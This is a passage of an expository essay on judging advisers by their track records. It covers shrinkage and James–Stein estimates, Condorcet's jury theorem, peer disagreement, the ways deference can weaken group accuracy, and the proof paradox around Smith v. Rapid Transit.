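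Shrinkage can also change which of two advisers ranks higher. In the first of these groups, a forecaster with 140 right out of 200 has a raw record of 70%, well below her colleague's 80% (16 out of 20). But her estimate is (57 + 140)/295, or about 67%, against his 63%, so she is the better choice. Shrinkage also raises the estimates of people with a bad start. Somebody who got 8 out of 20 right has an estimate of about 57%, close enough to the average that it would be rash to discount him heavily.

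The batters fit the same formula. Efron and Morris gave each player's own record a weight of 21%, which over 45 at-bats corresponds to a k of about 170, so a hitter would need about 170 at-bats before his own average should count as much as the group's. Efron and Hastie, in *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, tried a version with 90 at-bats per player, half of them real and half simulated. The total squared error was 0.0425 for the raw averages, 0.0266 for predicting the group average for everyone, and 0.0218 for the James–Stein estimates. The raw averages were closer in accuracy to the group average than they had been with 45 at-bats, but they were still less accurate.

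Insurers arrived at this rule well before statisticians made it famous, and actuaries call it *credibility theory*. Suppose haulage firms average 10 claims a year per 100 lorries, and one firm with 20 lorries had 4 claims last year, a rate of 20 per 100. The firm's high rate may be bad luck, but it is also some evidence of carelessness. The actuary therefore gives the firm's own rate a weight Z = n/(n + K), called its credibility, where n is the number of lorry-years observed, and gives the class rate the remaining weight. If K is 80, one year with 20 lorries has a credibility of 20%, and the insurer expects 12 claims per 100 lorries. After sixteen years at the same rate, the credibility would be 80% and the expected figure 18. Albert Whitney proposed a formula of this shape in 1918, and the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave it its standard modern derivation in 1967. For outcomes that either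 happen or don't, Bühlmann's K is the k above.

### Stein's result

The derivation assumed that somebody knows s. Usually nobody does, but the records themselves contain a clue, because any spread beyond what luck would produce must come from ability. The James–Stein estimate exploits this. Call the number of people N, the luck variance of each record σ², and the sum of the squared distances of the records from their mean S. Each person's own record then gets the weight

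w = 1 − (N − 3) × σ² / S

For the batters, σ² is 0.00433 and S is about 0.0825, so w is 1 − 15 × 0.00433/0.0825, or about 0.21. If the players had differed more, S would have been larger and each player's own record would have received more weight. With only four or five people, S is a poor guide to how much they really differ, so it makes more sense to take s from experience with similar groups.

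Statisticians were shocked by a proof that shrinkage helps even when the people are not similar. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that anyone estimating three or more quantities at once can always improve on the raw averages, and he and his student Willard James published the formula in 1961. The version that shrinks towards the group's own mean needs at least four quantities. If the errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with the same known variance, its expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw averages, whatever the true values are. Batting averages meet these conditions only approximately, but according to Efron the effect is not sensitive to the exact form of the errors.

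The theorem doesn't require the quantities to be related. Efron and Morris added the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago to the eighteen batting averages, and shrinking all nineteen figures towards their common mean still lowers the expected total error. Vassend and colleagues point out an odd consequence. Suppose 40% of a sample of Chicago's cars are foreign. The common mean is about 27%, so the estimate for foreign cars moves down from 40%. If the percentage of domestic cars, 60%, had been recorded instead, that estimate would move down too. The two estimates then add up to less than 100%, although each belongs to a set of nineteen with a lower expected total error than the raw figures.

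Some statisticians hold that nobody should shrink an estimate without prior grounds for choosing the target, and the Chicago example shows why. The objection to shrinking a forecaster towards the average of other forecasters is much weaker when the class is sensible. The clash disappears if everyone's record counts the same thing. Recording all the batters by their failures changes the target to .735 but leads to the same predictions as before.

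The gain also depends on choosing a good reference class. On a scale where each raw figure has an expected squared error of 1, the total for eighteen raw figures is 18. Shrinking reduces that total to 3 if all eighteen true values are equal. If the true values are spread ten times as widely as the luck, the saving that the theorem guarantees is under 1%. Shrinking a batter's figure towards a set of car statistics can still be expected to gain something, but hardly ever enough to be worth the trouble.

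### Clemente and the exceptional individual

Stein's result concerns the total error, so shrinkage can make estimates less accurate for some individuals, predictably the unusual ones. Efron ran a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error for each of the nine and nearly doubled it for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. The total still fell, from 10.12 to 8.13. Efron and Morris calculated that with eighteen players, one player's expected squared error can rise to 4.6 times that of his raw record.

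In 1970, shrinkage made the estimate for Clemente only slightly worse. His shrunk estimate of .290 was 56 points too low, while his raw .400 was 54 points too high, because luck as well as skill had raised his April average. To measure the typical effect, Efron and Hastie treated each player's later average as his true ability and simulated a thousand starts to the season, with 90 at-bats each. Shrinkage did better for fourteen players and worse for four, the two best and the two worst. Clemente's typical error rose from 49 points to 77, and all one thousand of his shrunk estimates fell below his later average of .346. Efron and Hastie remark that he could fairly have complained if his club had used the method to set his salary.

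That complaint is stronger as a point about fairness than as advice to somebody making a prediction. The simulation fixes a player's true ability and measures how he fares over many records. Somebody judging a stranger has one record and doesn't know the ability behind it. A few of the strangers who hit .400 over 45 at-bats will be as good as Clemente, and many more will be decent hitters on a good run. A heavily shrunk estimate is sensible for all of them, even though it will be much too low for the few, because the record doesn't show which ones they are.

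But Efron and Hastie point out that any baseball fan knew Clemente had led the league in hitting over the previous several years, and would not have pooled him with "17 ordinary hitters". Statisticians call this problem a failure of *exchangeability*. The members of a group are exchangeable for a particular judge if she knows no reason to treat them differently, so that before seeing their records she would make the same predictions if someone shuffled their names. Efron and Morris chose the other seventeen players for the number of times they had batted, but they picked Clemente because they knew he was exceptional.

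When the judge knows of a difference, she can often adjust for it before shrinking. Efron has data on 157 healthy volunteers whose kidney scores fall with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the line fitted to all the volunteers gives −1.46 at that age. Shrinking his score towards the overall average would let the scores of people in their twenties influence his estimate. Shrinking it towards the line with Efron's formula gives about −0.45. For forecasters, the judge might similarly adjust for experience or results from earlier years. For Clemente, the simplest remedy was to count his previous seasons, which would have made his record long enough to need very little shrinking towards the other players' average.

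Sometimes the judge suspects that the group includes exceptional people but doesn't know who they are. For this case, Efron and Morris proposed the *limited-translation* estimator, which shrinks as before but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the person's own record. If the limit is one standard deviation of luck, 66 points, Clemente's estimate stops at .334, much closer to the .346 he went on to hit. According to Efron, this loses only about 10% of the overall advantage in the baseball case. The original paper tried two limits. One also put Clemente at .334 and reduced the total squared error from 5.01 to about 4.5. The stricter one put him at .351 and raised the total to about 5.8.

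The limit protects anyone with an extreme record, even if the record is due to luck. Munson batted .178 at first and .316 afterwards. Shrinkage had raised his estimate to .244, still far too low, and the two limits lowered it to .233 and .218. So the rule that improved Clemente's estimate made the largest error in the sample larger. That seems unavoidable for any rule that uses only 45 at-bats, which are too few to distinguish a great hitter from a lucky one or a poor hitter from an unlucky one.

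Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, argue that the fault lies in the usual method's assumption that ability is normally distributed, which makes extreme ability very rare. Under that assumption, it is correct to shrink every record by the same proportion. Assuming a larger spread doesn't solve the problem, because it weakens the shrinkage for ordinary players too. Pericchi and Pérez instead use distributions with heavier tails, which make extreme ability less rare. Records near the average then shrink about as much as before, or slightly more, while the class average has less influence on a player the further his record is from it. With one such distribution, the Cauchy, a sufficiently extreme record makes the class average almost irrelevant.

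The best heavy-tailed models had up to 7% less prediction error on these players than the standard method. This is weak evidence for heavy tails in general, because Efron and Morris deliberately included a star in the sample. Whether to assume heavy tails for a group of doctors or forecasters depends on how often such groups contain someone far better than the rest, and eighteen short records are too few to settle that.

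## One dissenter against a majority

Shrinkage estimates how accurate one person is, but a listener may still have to choose between that person's answer and the majority's. Suppose an engineer with a long record is right on 90% of yes/no questions about bridges, and she thinks a certain bridge is unsafe. Most of a crowd, whose members are each right 60% of the time on such questions, think it is safe. Her record is far better than any one member's, but, as with the eleven voters at the start, the crowd's pooled judgement may still be more accurate than hers.

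In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the standard reason for siding with the majority. His *jury theorem* assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows.

The reason is that chance matters less in a large group. Among n voters who are each right with probability p, the share who are right averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The majority is wrong only if that share falls below one half. As n grows, the standard deviation shrinks but the distance from p to one half stays fixed. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the standard deviation is about five percentage points and the distance is ten, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 51% of the time,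 the majority is right about 58% of the time with 101 voters and about 98% of the time with 10,001.

By the same mathematics, if each of the 10,001 voters is right 49% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A class average from easier questions could easily hide that two-point difference.

### How many votes an expert is worth

Suppose that before anyone answers, the bridge is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that everyone's accuracy is the same either way. The engineer is nine times as likely to say "unsafe" if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe (90% against 10%), so her answer makes the odds 9 to 1. Each independent voter who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of his own answer. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight:

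weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Accuracy | Weight | Net margin needed to outweigh the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the engineer) | 2.20 | |
| 60% | 0.41 | 6 votes |
| 55% | 0.20 | 11 votes |
| 51% | 0.04 | 55 votes |

If five of the 60% voters contradict the engineer and nobody supports her, she still has a 54% chance of being right. If six do, her chance drops to 44%. Only the margin matters, because opposite votes of equal weight cancel, so a 53 to 47 split against her counts as much as six votes to none. But a hundred such voters will usually split by more than that. If they split 60 to 40 against her, the odds that she is wrong are about 370 to 1.

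These weights depend on good estimates of accuracy. If the voters are right 55% of the time instead of 60%, it takes nearly twice as many of them to outweigh her. Her 90% also needs to come from a long record. Suppose it came from only 18 right answers out of 20, and she belonged to a group like the earlier forecasters (60% on average, with a standard deviation of five points). Shrinkage would then lower her estimated accuracy to about 65%, and a margin of two votes would outweigh her.

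### Copied votes

If everyone in the crowd copied one person who is right 60% of the time, their votes have a combined weight of 0.41, no matter how many people vote. The engineer then has a six-in-seven chance of being right. For the same reason, an AI forecaster that only repeats a market price adds no information to the market.

A listener usually doesn't know whether people copied. Suppose six voters all contradict the engineer, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that they all copied one source and a 90% chance that they judged independently. The chance of six identical votes is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.102 if those votes are right, and 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.044 if they are wrong. The six votes therefore multiply the odds by only 2.3, whereas six votes known to be independent would multiply them by 11.4.

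On these assumptions, a unanimous group's combined factor never exceeds 2.8, however large the group, so it can't outweigh the engineer's factor of 9. Independent people who are right only 60% of the time rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests that they copied. A 60–40 split would be much stronger evidence for the majority's answer, because people who had all copied one source couldn't have split. The difference is smaller in practice, because copying is seldom all-or-nothing. Unanimity is also less suspicious on easy questions, where independent people would agree anyway.

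Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it, and couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly doesn't infer that the students were unreliable. Someone who adopts a good teacher's view may be right more often than if she had worked alone, but her agreement adds nothing to the evidence the teacher's opinion already provided.

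### Averaging estimates

When people estimate a quantity instead of voting, the usual way to pool their answers is to average them. Suppose a bridge is 50 metres long and three people estimate 39, 51 and 66 metres. Their average is 52, which has a squared error of 4. The three individual squared errors are 121, 1 and 256, with a mean of 126. The squared distances of the estimates from their own average are 169, 1 and 196, with a mean of 122. This second mean measures the group's *diversity*, and the three figures always fit together:

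crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

4 = 126 − 122

Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never higher than the members' average squared error. It can be higher than the best member's, and here the person who said 51 beat the crowd. Averaging also does little to reduce errors that everyone shares. If the estimates had been 60, 62 and 64, the members' average squared error would have been about 147 and the crowd's 144.

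The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to using this identity as an argument for modesty. He points out that it is pure algebra and would hold just as well if the "estimates" were the brightnesses of fireflies. It also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose the true value is 50, the three people say 51, 59 and 66, and the penalty is the square root of the error. Their penalties are 1, 3 and 4, which average 2.67, but the penalty for their average estimate is 2.94, so they would do better on average by picking one of the three estimates at random.

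The economist Robin Hanson replied that people should average their probabilities, not their final estimates, and then choose whatever answer suits the penalty. This is a good reply, because under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score that Yudkowsky prefers for probabilities, an averaged forecast never does worse than its contributors do on average. But this guarantee only compares the averaged forecast with the average contributor. As Yudkowsky says, the real dispute is whether someone may believe that she is better than the average contributor, and a long record can give her grounds to believe it.

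### Average opinion as the default

The cryptographer Hal Finney, in *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, proposed that on most issues people should start from the average opinion of humanity and depart from it only for very strong reasons. He imagines opinions spread along a bell curve, with the truth some distance from the peak. Only people whose opinions are closer to the truth than the peak is would do better to keep them, and these people are always fewer than half. If the average is wrong by half a standard deviation of opinion, they are about 34% of the population; if it is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation, they are about 8%.

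Many more people than that presumably feel sure they are among the exceptions. Finney therefore argues that it isn't enough for one's own view to seem sound, since overconfidence would make it seem sound anyway. One objection is that majoritarianism is self-defeating because most people reject it. Finney replies that people do follow the crowd on many matters of survival, and that overconfidence is unlikely to have led him to a doctrine of distrusting his own judgement.

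Hanson's *Challenges of Majoritarianism* lists questions that the doctrine would have to answer. Should we count people who don't understand the question? Should we weigh opinions by education? What if the average differs from the view of the obvious experts, or from the price in a busy betting market? The method of averaging also matters. If one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric average (the square root of their product) is 1%. These questions leave majoritarianism without a definite recommendation on many subjects, and choosing whom to include is the reference class problem again. Still, Hanson argues in Finney's favour that even people who think they are better than average should grant that an average person would do well to adopt the average view.

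Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has defended epistemic modesty at length, recommends deferring to experts instead of to humanity at large. He thinks regularly betting against expert consensus makes sense only if experts are wrong reasonably often and the dissenter can tell when. The second condition is harder to meet, because a dissenter could know that a tenth of medical consensus is mistaken and still lose by rejecting the wrong tenth. Lewis would accept a clear record of successful dissent as evidence, but not one or two famous wins. He also thinks people can investigate an unpopular idea as if it were true while still believing that the experts are probably right.

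Deferring to a majority on everything brings a further problem. Pettit (2007), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, begins with a witness who thinks she saw a car go through a red light and finds that most of the equally well-placed bystanders contradict her. It seems reasonable for her to give way about the light. But suppose she asks three people about several connected claims:

| | The car ran the light | The car was speeding | It did both |
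|---|---|---|---|
| First bystander | yes | yes | yes |
| Second bystander | yes | no | no |
| Third bystander | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each bystander is consistent, but the majority view is contradictory. If the witness adopts it on every point, she will believe that the car ran the light, that it was speeding and that it didn't do both. Deferring to a majority is therefore easier on a belief that stands mostly alone than on one that is tied to many others. Here she could defer about the light and the speed, which people observed, and work out for herself whether the car did both.

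Pettit suggested deferring only to large majorities. List (2014), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, replies that this can also lead to contradictions, depending on the threshold and on how the beliefs are connected. For the three claims in the table, a threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions. Every consistent person must reject at least one of the three majority answers, so the answers can't all have more than two-thirds support. With ten claims that can't all be true, the threshold would have to be nine-tenths, and on most contested subjects the witness would rarely find a majority that large.

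### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people disagree and neither has the better record. They call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. On the *equal weight view*, the strongest form of what philosophers call conciliation, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own. If one juror is 80% confident that the defendant is guilty and her peer is 20% confident, both should move to 50%.

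Adam Elga's argument for this view relies on track records. Suppose you and a peer judge a long series of claims, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident that she is wrong. After many disagreements, you would be almost certain that your record was better than hers even though nobody had checked any answers, which Elga considers absurd.

Kelly agrees that such a policy would be absurd but denies that the only alternative is equal weight. In one of his cases, two peers study evidence that supports a hypothesis to degree 0.3. Both misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They then split the difference at 0.8. The equal weight view implies that 0.8 is the reasonable opinion for them, but Kelly doubts that averaging two mistaken opinions can so easily produce a reasonable one.

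His *total evidence view* counts both the original evidence and how people have responded to it. He imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and correctly recognises her proof as sound. One after another, her colleagues examine it independently and reject it. She should lose some confidence after the first rejection and a good deal after all of them, even though she is right, because she can't be certain she hasn't made a mistake. But a genuine proof is powerful evidence, and one colleague's rejection doesn't cancel it. As more independent peers weigh in, their opinions count for more relative to the original evidence, until they almost entirely determine what it is reasonable to believe.

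The two views agree about a listener who can't follow the proof. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only what a group of peers think should give each of them equal weight. The views differ about the dissenter herself, and Kelly's is hard for her to use as advice because, as he concedes, bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. A mathematician with a faulty proof would also believe that her proof entitled her to hold out.

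Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, addresses this difficulty with an independence requirement. When people have reason to doubt a piece of their reasoning, they should assess its reliability without assuming that it is correct. A doctor who has been awake for 27 hours can't dismiss the worry about his dosage calculation by noting that the figures on the chart support the dose. But he can use facts *about* his reasoning, such as how often he gets these calculations right when tired.

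That distinction explains why dissenters can sometimes stand firm. Suppose two friends each do a simple sum several times, on paper and with a calculator, and one gets 17 and the other 13. Two careful people would almost never get different answers this way, so one of them is probably joking, confused or not really checking. Each knows that she isn't, so she can suspect the other without assuming her own answer is right.

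In Christensen's other example, a maths test contains decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You reject answer C as a decoy, and an equally able friend chooses it. You can reasonably keep your answer, because people who think they have spotted a decoy are usually right. But suppose the test also contains answers that only look like decoys, and in past disagreements of this kind your friend has been right as often as you. You then have to take her answer as seriously as your own, although your reasoning about the problem hasn't changed.

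### How well each record is known

Two people can have the same estimated accuracy even though one estimate comes from a thousand answers and the other is little more than a guess. Worsnip (2014) argues in *Disagreement about Disagreement?* that this difference determines how people should respond to disagreement. An estimate of someone's reliability is *resilient* if new evidence would hardly change it.

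In Worsnip's first case, he and his friend Cat work out what another friend owes for dinner and get $21.74 and $22.74. He knows from many similar occasions that Cat is as good at arithmetic as he is, so he should become much less confident in his answer. In the second, he meets a stranger called David at a philosophy conference and assumes that David is about as reliable as other philosophers, himself included. David then tells him that disguised lizards run the world's governments. Worsnip should keep his opinion about lizards and lower his opinion of David, because his estimate of David's reliability rested on so little evidence that a single remark can overturn it.

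Worsnip supports this with an example adapted from the philosopher Roger White. Suppose you know that you are right 90% of the time, and your colleague is equally likely to be right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. Your best estimate of her accuracy is then also 90%. If your errors are independent, you will disagree on a yes/no question 22%, 18% or 14% of the time. A disagreement is therefore some evidence that she is right only 85% of the time, and it lowers your estimate of her accuracy from 90% to about 89.3%.

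White accepts this step but thinks resilience matters only through its effect on such estimates. For a single disagreement, the arithmetic supports him. The chance that you are right and she is wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of the reverse is the same, so you should still be 50% confident, however uncertain you were about her. On your next disagreement you may favour yourself slightly, at about 52%. Over several hundred questions, the rate of disagreement would show fairly clearly which type she is, even if nobody ever learned the right answers. Disagreements alone can therefore reveal a weak judge if somebody else's accuracy is already known. This doesn't refute Elga, whose two friends had no prior reason to think either was better.

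The lizard case can also be explained without resilience. If the rest of Worsnip's evidence gives the lizard theory a one-in-a-million chance, the word of a man who is right 90% of the time raises that to only about nine in a million. This calculation treats the evidence against the theory as separate from Worsnip's own verdict on it, as Kelly would. Resilience still explains why David should lose his good reputation and Cat should keep hers.

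### When deference weakens the pool

Lewis recognises that the modesty he recommends can lead a group to count one person's view more than once. Suppose Adam gives an event an 80% chance while Beatrice and Charlie each privately put it at 40%. The average of the three is about 53%. But if Beatrice moves halfway towards Adam before announcing her estimate, she says 60% and the average rises to 60%, because Adam's view has counted one and a half times. To avoid this, Lewis recommends that people publish the estimate that reflects how things look to them, but act on the one they reach after hearing everybody else.

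Skipper's *Wise Groups and Humble Persons* shows how much deference can reduce a group's accuracy. Two quiz teams have 99 members each. On both teams, the captain is right 80% of the time and the other 98 members are each right 60% of the time. The captain answers first, everyone sees her answer, and the majority vote becomes the team's answer. On one team, the members sensibly trust the captain more than themselves and all vote as she does, so the team is right 80% of the time. On the other, the members ignore her answer and vote independently, and the team is right about 98% of the time. Deferring raises the other members' individual accuracy from 60% to 80% but makes the team about 18 points less accurate.

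Deferring to the captain works better than an equal, independent vote when she is much more accurate than the others. If she is right 90% of the time and they are each right 55% of the time, the team that defers is right 90% of the time and the independent team about 86%. A team could beat both by voting independently and weighting each vote by the voter's log-odds of being right. This would use the members' information, which complete deference throws away, without undervaluing the captain's. Her vote would count as much as about eleven members' votes, and the team would be right about 93% of the time.

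Skipper's solution resembles Lewis's. Team members can believe the captain but vote for whatever they thought before hearing her. But they shouldn't ignore all outside advice. Suppose a hundred voters are each right 55% of the time and are divided into fifty pairs, each with its own adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the voters ignore the advisers, the majority is right about 82% of the time. If they follow them, there are in effect only fifty independent votes, but the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If all hundred followed a single adviser, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

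A member can also improve without copying anyone and still make her group worse. Daoust (2022), in *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability*, describes a jury of three that decides five cases by majority vote:

| | Cases judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| William | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Harry | 2, 3, 5 | 60% |
| Melania, old method | 4, 5 | 40% |
| Majority, with her old method | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |
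| Melania, new method | 1, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Majority, with her new method | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |

Under her old method, Melania was right in only the two cases where William and Harry disagreed, so her deciding vote was always correct. Her new method makes her right more often, but she is now wrong in case 5, where her vote decides the verdict, so the jury gets that case wrong. Her extra correct votes don't change any verdicts, because William and Harry are both wrong in case 1 and both right in case 3.

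The effect also appears beyond the table of five convenient cases, in a larger example from Daoust where 65% of questions are ordinary and 35% are unusual. Regular jurors are right on 99% of the ordinary questions and half the unusual ones, while erratic jurors are right on 10% of the ordinary questions and 90% of the unusual ones. Overall, a regular juror is right about 82% of the time and an erratic one 38%. Yet five regular jurors are right about 82.5% of the time as a group, and three regular jurors with two erratic ones are right about 91% of the time. Selecting the jury by overall accuracy would exclude the two people who improve it most. If the organisers could tell which questions were unusual, they could do better still by using the erratic jurors only for those, but Daoust notes that even the jurors may not know which ones they are.

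In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends a similar separation between belief and vote when experts advise the public. A doctor giving a second opinion can set the first doctor's diagnosis aside and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if her overall belief gives the first diagnosis some weight. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement between experts is a better guide to the truth when they haven't directly influenced each other's opinions.

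If two doctors are each right about 80% of the time on yes/no diagnoses and judge independently, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree. If the second doctor instead copies the first one's answer half the time, she is still right 80% of the time, but the two are right only about 86% of the time when they agree. Copying makes them agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

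Other things often aren't equal, so copied agreement can be more reliable than independent agreement. Two junior doctors who are each right 60% of the time are right about 69% of the time when they agree independently. If both follow a consultant who is right 80% of the time, their agreement is right 80% of the time. A second doctor might also copy the first mainly when the first is correct. For the two 80% doctors, though, she would have to copy more than sixteen correct diagnoses for every wrong one before their agreement became more informative than independent agreement. A patient who hears that two doctors agree should therefore ask whether the second saw the first one's diagnosis before making her own.

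## Smith v. Rapid Transit and evidence from group membership

Agreement between two doctors means little to a patient who doesn't know how reliable they are. If a doctor has no record of her own, the patient has to rely on the accuracy of doctors like her. Courts are reluctant to rule against a person or a company on evidence about a group, and much of the debate about whether they should be reluctant goes back to Smith v. Rapid Transit, a Massachusetts case about a traffic accident.

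At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a woman named Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She swerved and hit a parked car. She remembered the bus as a "great big, long, wide affair" but couldn't say whose it was. She sued the Rapid Transit company, which had the only franchise for a bus line on that street. According to its timetable, a bus left Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip that included Main Street. Smith was driving towards Winthrop Highlands, so a Rapid Transit bus could well have been coming the other way.

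The trial judge directed a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide, and the state's highest court upheld him. Spalding (1945) gave the court's reasons in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*. The franchise didn't stop private or chartered buses from using the street, so who owned the bus was a matter of conjecture. At most, the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured Smith, but a court needs evidence that produces actual belief. He quoted an earlier case in which the court said that even if most of this year's cars are coloured, that doesn't justify concluding that a new car whose colour hasn't been described is coloured and not black.

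The opinion doesn't mention blue buses or percentages. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) points out that Smith's evidence contained no statistics. The familiar figures come from later retellings. In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss quotes one by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. In it, the driver sees that the bus is blue, the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the city's blue buses, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 20%. No other company has buses nearby. People often shorten this to "80% of the buses are blue".

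The retelling removes the court's main worry that the bus might have belonged to someone else. Nobody had counted the chartered buses on the road in Winthrop at one in the morning, so the court had no reliable frequency to apply. The court may therefore have been right about Smith's evidence even if a firm figure of 80% should be enough.

### The proof paradox

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely than not to be true, which seems to mean a probability above 50%. The Blue Bus Company's share is well above 50%, yet most people are uncomfortable making the company pay on that evidence alone. Philosophers and lawyers call this conflict the *proof paradox*.

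Krauss describes two other standard cases. At a rodeo like the one Alfred attended, there are 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid and nobody issued tickets. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have climbed the fence. If that probability were enough to prove a claim, the organisers could sue all 1,000 and win every time, even against the 499 who paid. But a court that rejected every claim would make 501 mistakes, two more than if it accepted them all.

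The other case is criminal. A distant witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard. One prisoner hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, then rejoins them. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but convicting all 25 would mean convicting one innocent man.

Krauss argues that statistical evidence can be sufficient in both civil and criminal trials. He reasons that a trial is above all an attempt to find out what happened, and that courts that reject good evidence make more mistakes, which harm victims as well as defendants. He adds that American courts already accept statistics in some civil cases, such as those where nobody can tell exactly who caused the harm. But he mostly sets aside policy arguments, including those about incentives, and these are among the strongest against his view.

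### Base rates and reliable witnesses

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) sharpens the paradox by comparing two equally strong kinds of evidence. In one case, a witness who is about 70% reliable identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will readily base a finding on the witness's testimony but typically not on the market share.

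The comparison depends on what "70% reliable" means. Enoch and colleagues mean that about 70 of every 100 buses the witness identifies as Blue Bus buses really are, not that she correctly identifies 70% of the buses she sees. The *taxi problem*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, shows how much the two percentages can differ.

In a certain city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A cab causes an accident at night, and a witness says it was blue. Tests show that she identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. Suppose cabs of both colours are equally accident-prone, and imagine 100 such accidents. Blue cabs cause 15, and she says "blue" for 12 of them. Green cabs cause 85, and she mistakenly says "blue" for 17. So when she says "blue", the chance that she is right is

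P(blue | she says "blue") = 12 / (12 + 17) ≈ 41%

Most people answer 80%, which is the witness's reliability. The correct answer has to combine that with the *base rate*, the 15% of cabs that are blue. If half the city's cabs were blue, the same statement from her would be 80% likely to be true. A listener can therefore doubt what a witness says without thinking less of her eyesight or honesty. A court that ignored the base rate would hold the blue company liable for an accident it probably didn't cause.

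### Causal links, sensitivity and incentives

Thomson thinks people find market-share evidence inadequate because it lacks a causal connection with the fact in dispute. In her version of the case, Red Cab runs six out of ten cabs in town. If a bystander said the cab looked red, its being red would explain what he said. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain why one of them caused an accident. And if a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, his drunkenness could explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the traffic has no such connection with this accident.

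Thomson's concern is luck. Suppose two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. A jury that convicts the first man of murder on those numbers has good reason to think him guilty, but if he is, Thomson says, it is just luck that the verdict is true. She doesn't claim that causal evidence makes a conclusion more probable, since an eyewitness can be less reliable than a market share. Statistics can also be causal evidence. Those showing that a firm's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population suggest that the firm intends to discriminate, which would also explain why it turned down a particular applicant.

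Enoch and colleagues express a similar idea without her causal theory of knowledge, which they reject. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the market share would have been the same. The distinction also applies outside court. Someone whose only reason to believe her lottery ticket has lost is that the odds were a million to one doesn't know that it has lost. She can know it after checking a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint leaves her just as likely to be wrong.

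But a sensitive belief can still be probably false. The witness in the taxi problem would most likely have said "green" if the cab had been green, so believing her is sensitive, even though she is probably wrong.

Enoch and colleagues themselves deny that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only when its courts know the defendant is guilty, or one that falls short of that standard but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they call the other choice a kind of fetishism. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they stress that they never meant their account of knowledge to justify rules of evidence.

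Their case for those rules is about incentives. Suppose 98% of the people at a stadium are gatecrashers and courts will convict on that figure alone. John, standing outside, knows that if he goes in he will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. He would have a reason if courts required evidence that depends on what he does, such as a video of the fence.

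In the taxi problem, a court that blamed the green company for every accident would be right 85 times in 100, while one that always believed the witness would be right 80 times. But under the more accurate rule, the blue company would never pay for the accidents it caused and would have less reason to hire careful drivers. Enoch and colleagues accept that the balance between accuracy and incentives will vary from case to case. The green company, for instance, would still save money by preventing its own accidents, so only the blue company's incentives would suffer.

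An adviser's long personal record passes both philosophical tests. A forecaster's skill explains her past successes and makes her next answer more likely to be right, much as the driver's drunkenness explains two crashes. Her record is also sensitive, because somebody who is right 60% of the time has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 90 or more out of 100. A class average is not sensitive in this way, since it would be the same whether or not she was good. But Enoch and colleagues agree that statistics can make an action rational, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a questionable past. For the same reason, a listener who only needs to decide how much weight to give a stranger's answer can use a class average without claiming to know that the stranger is typical.

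### When the group is made up of people

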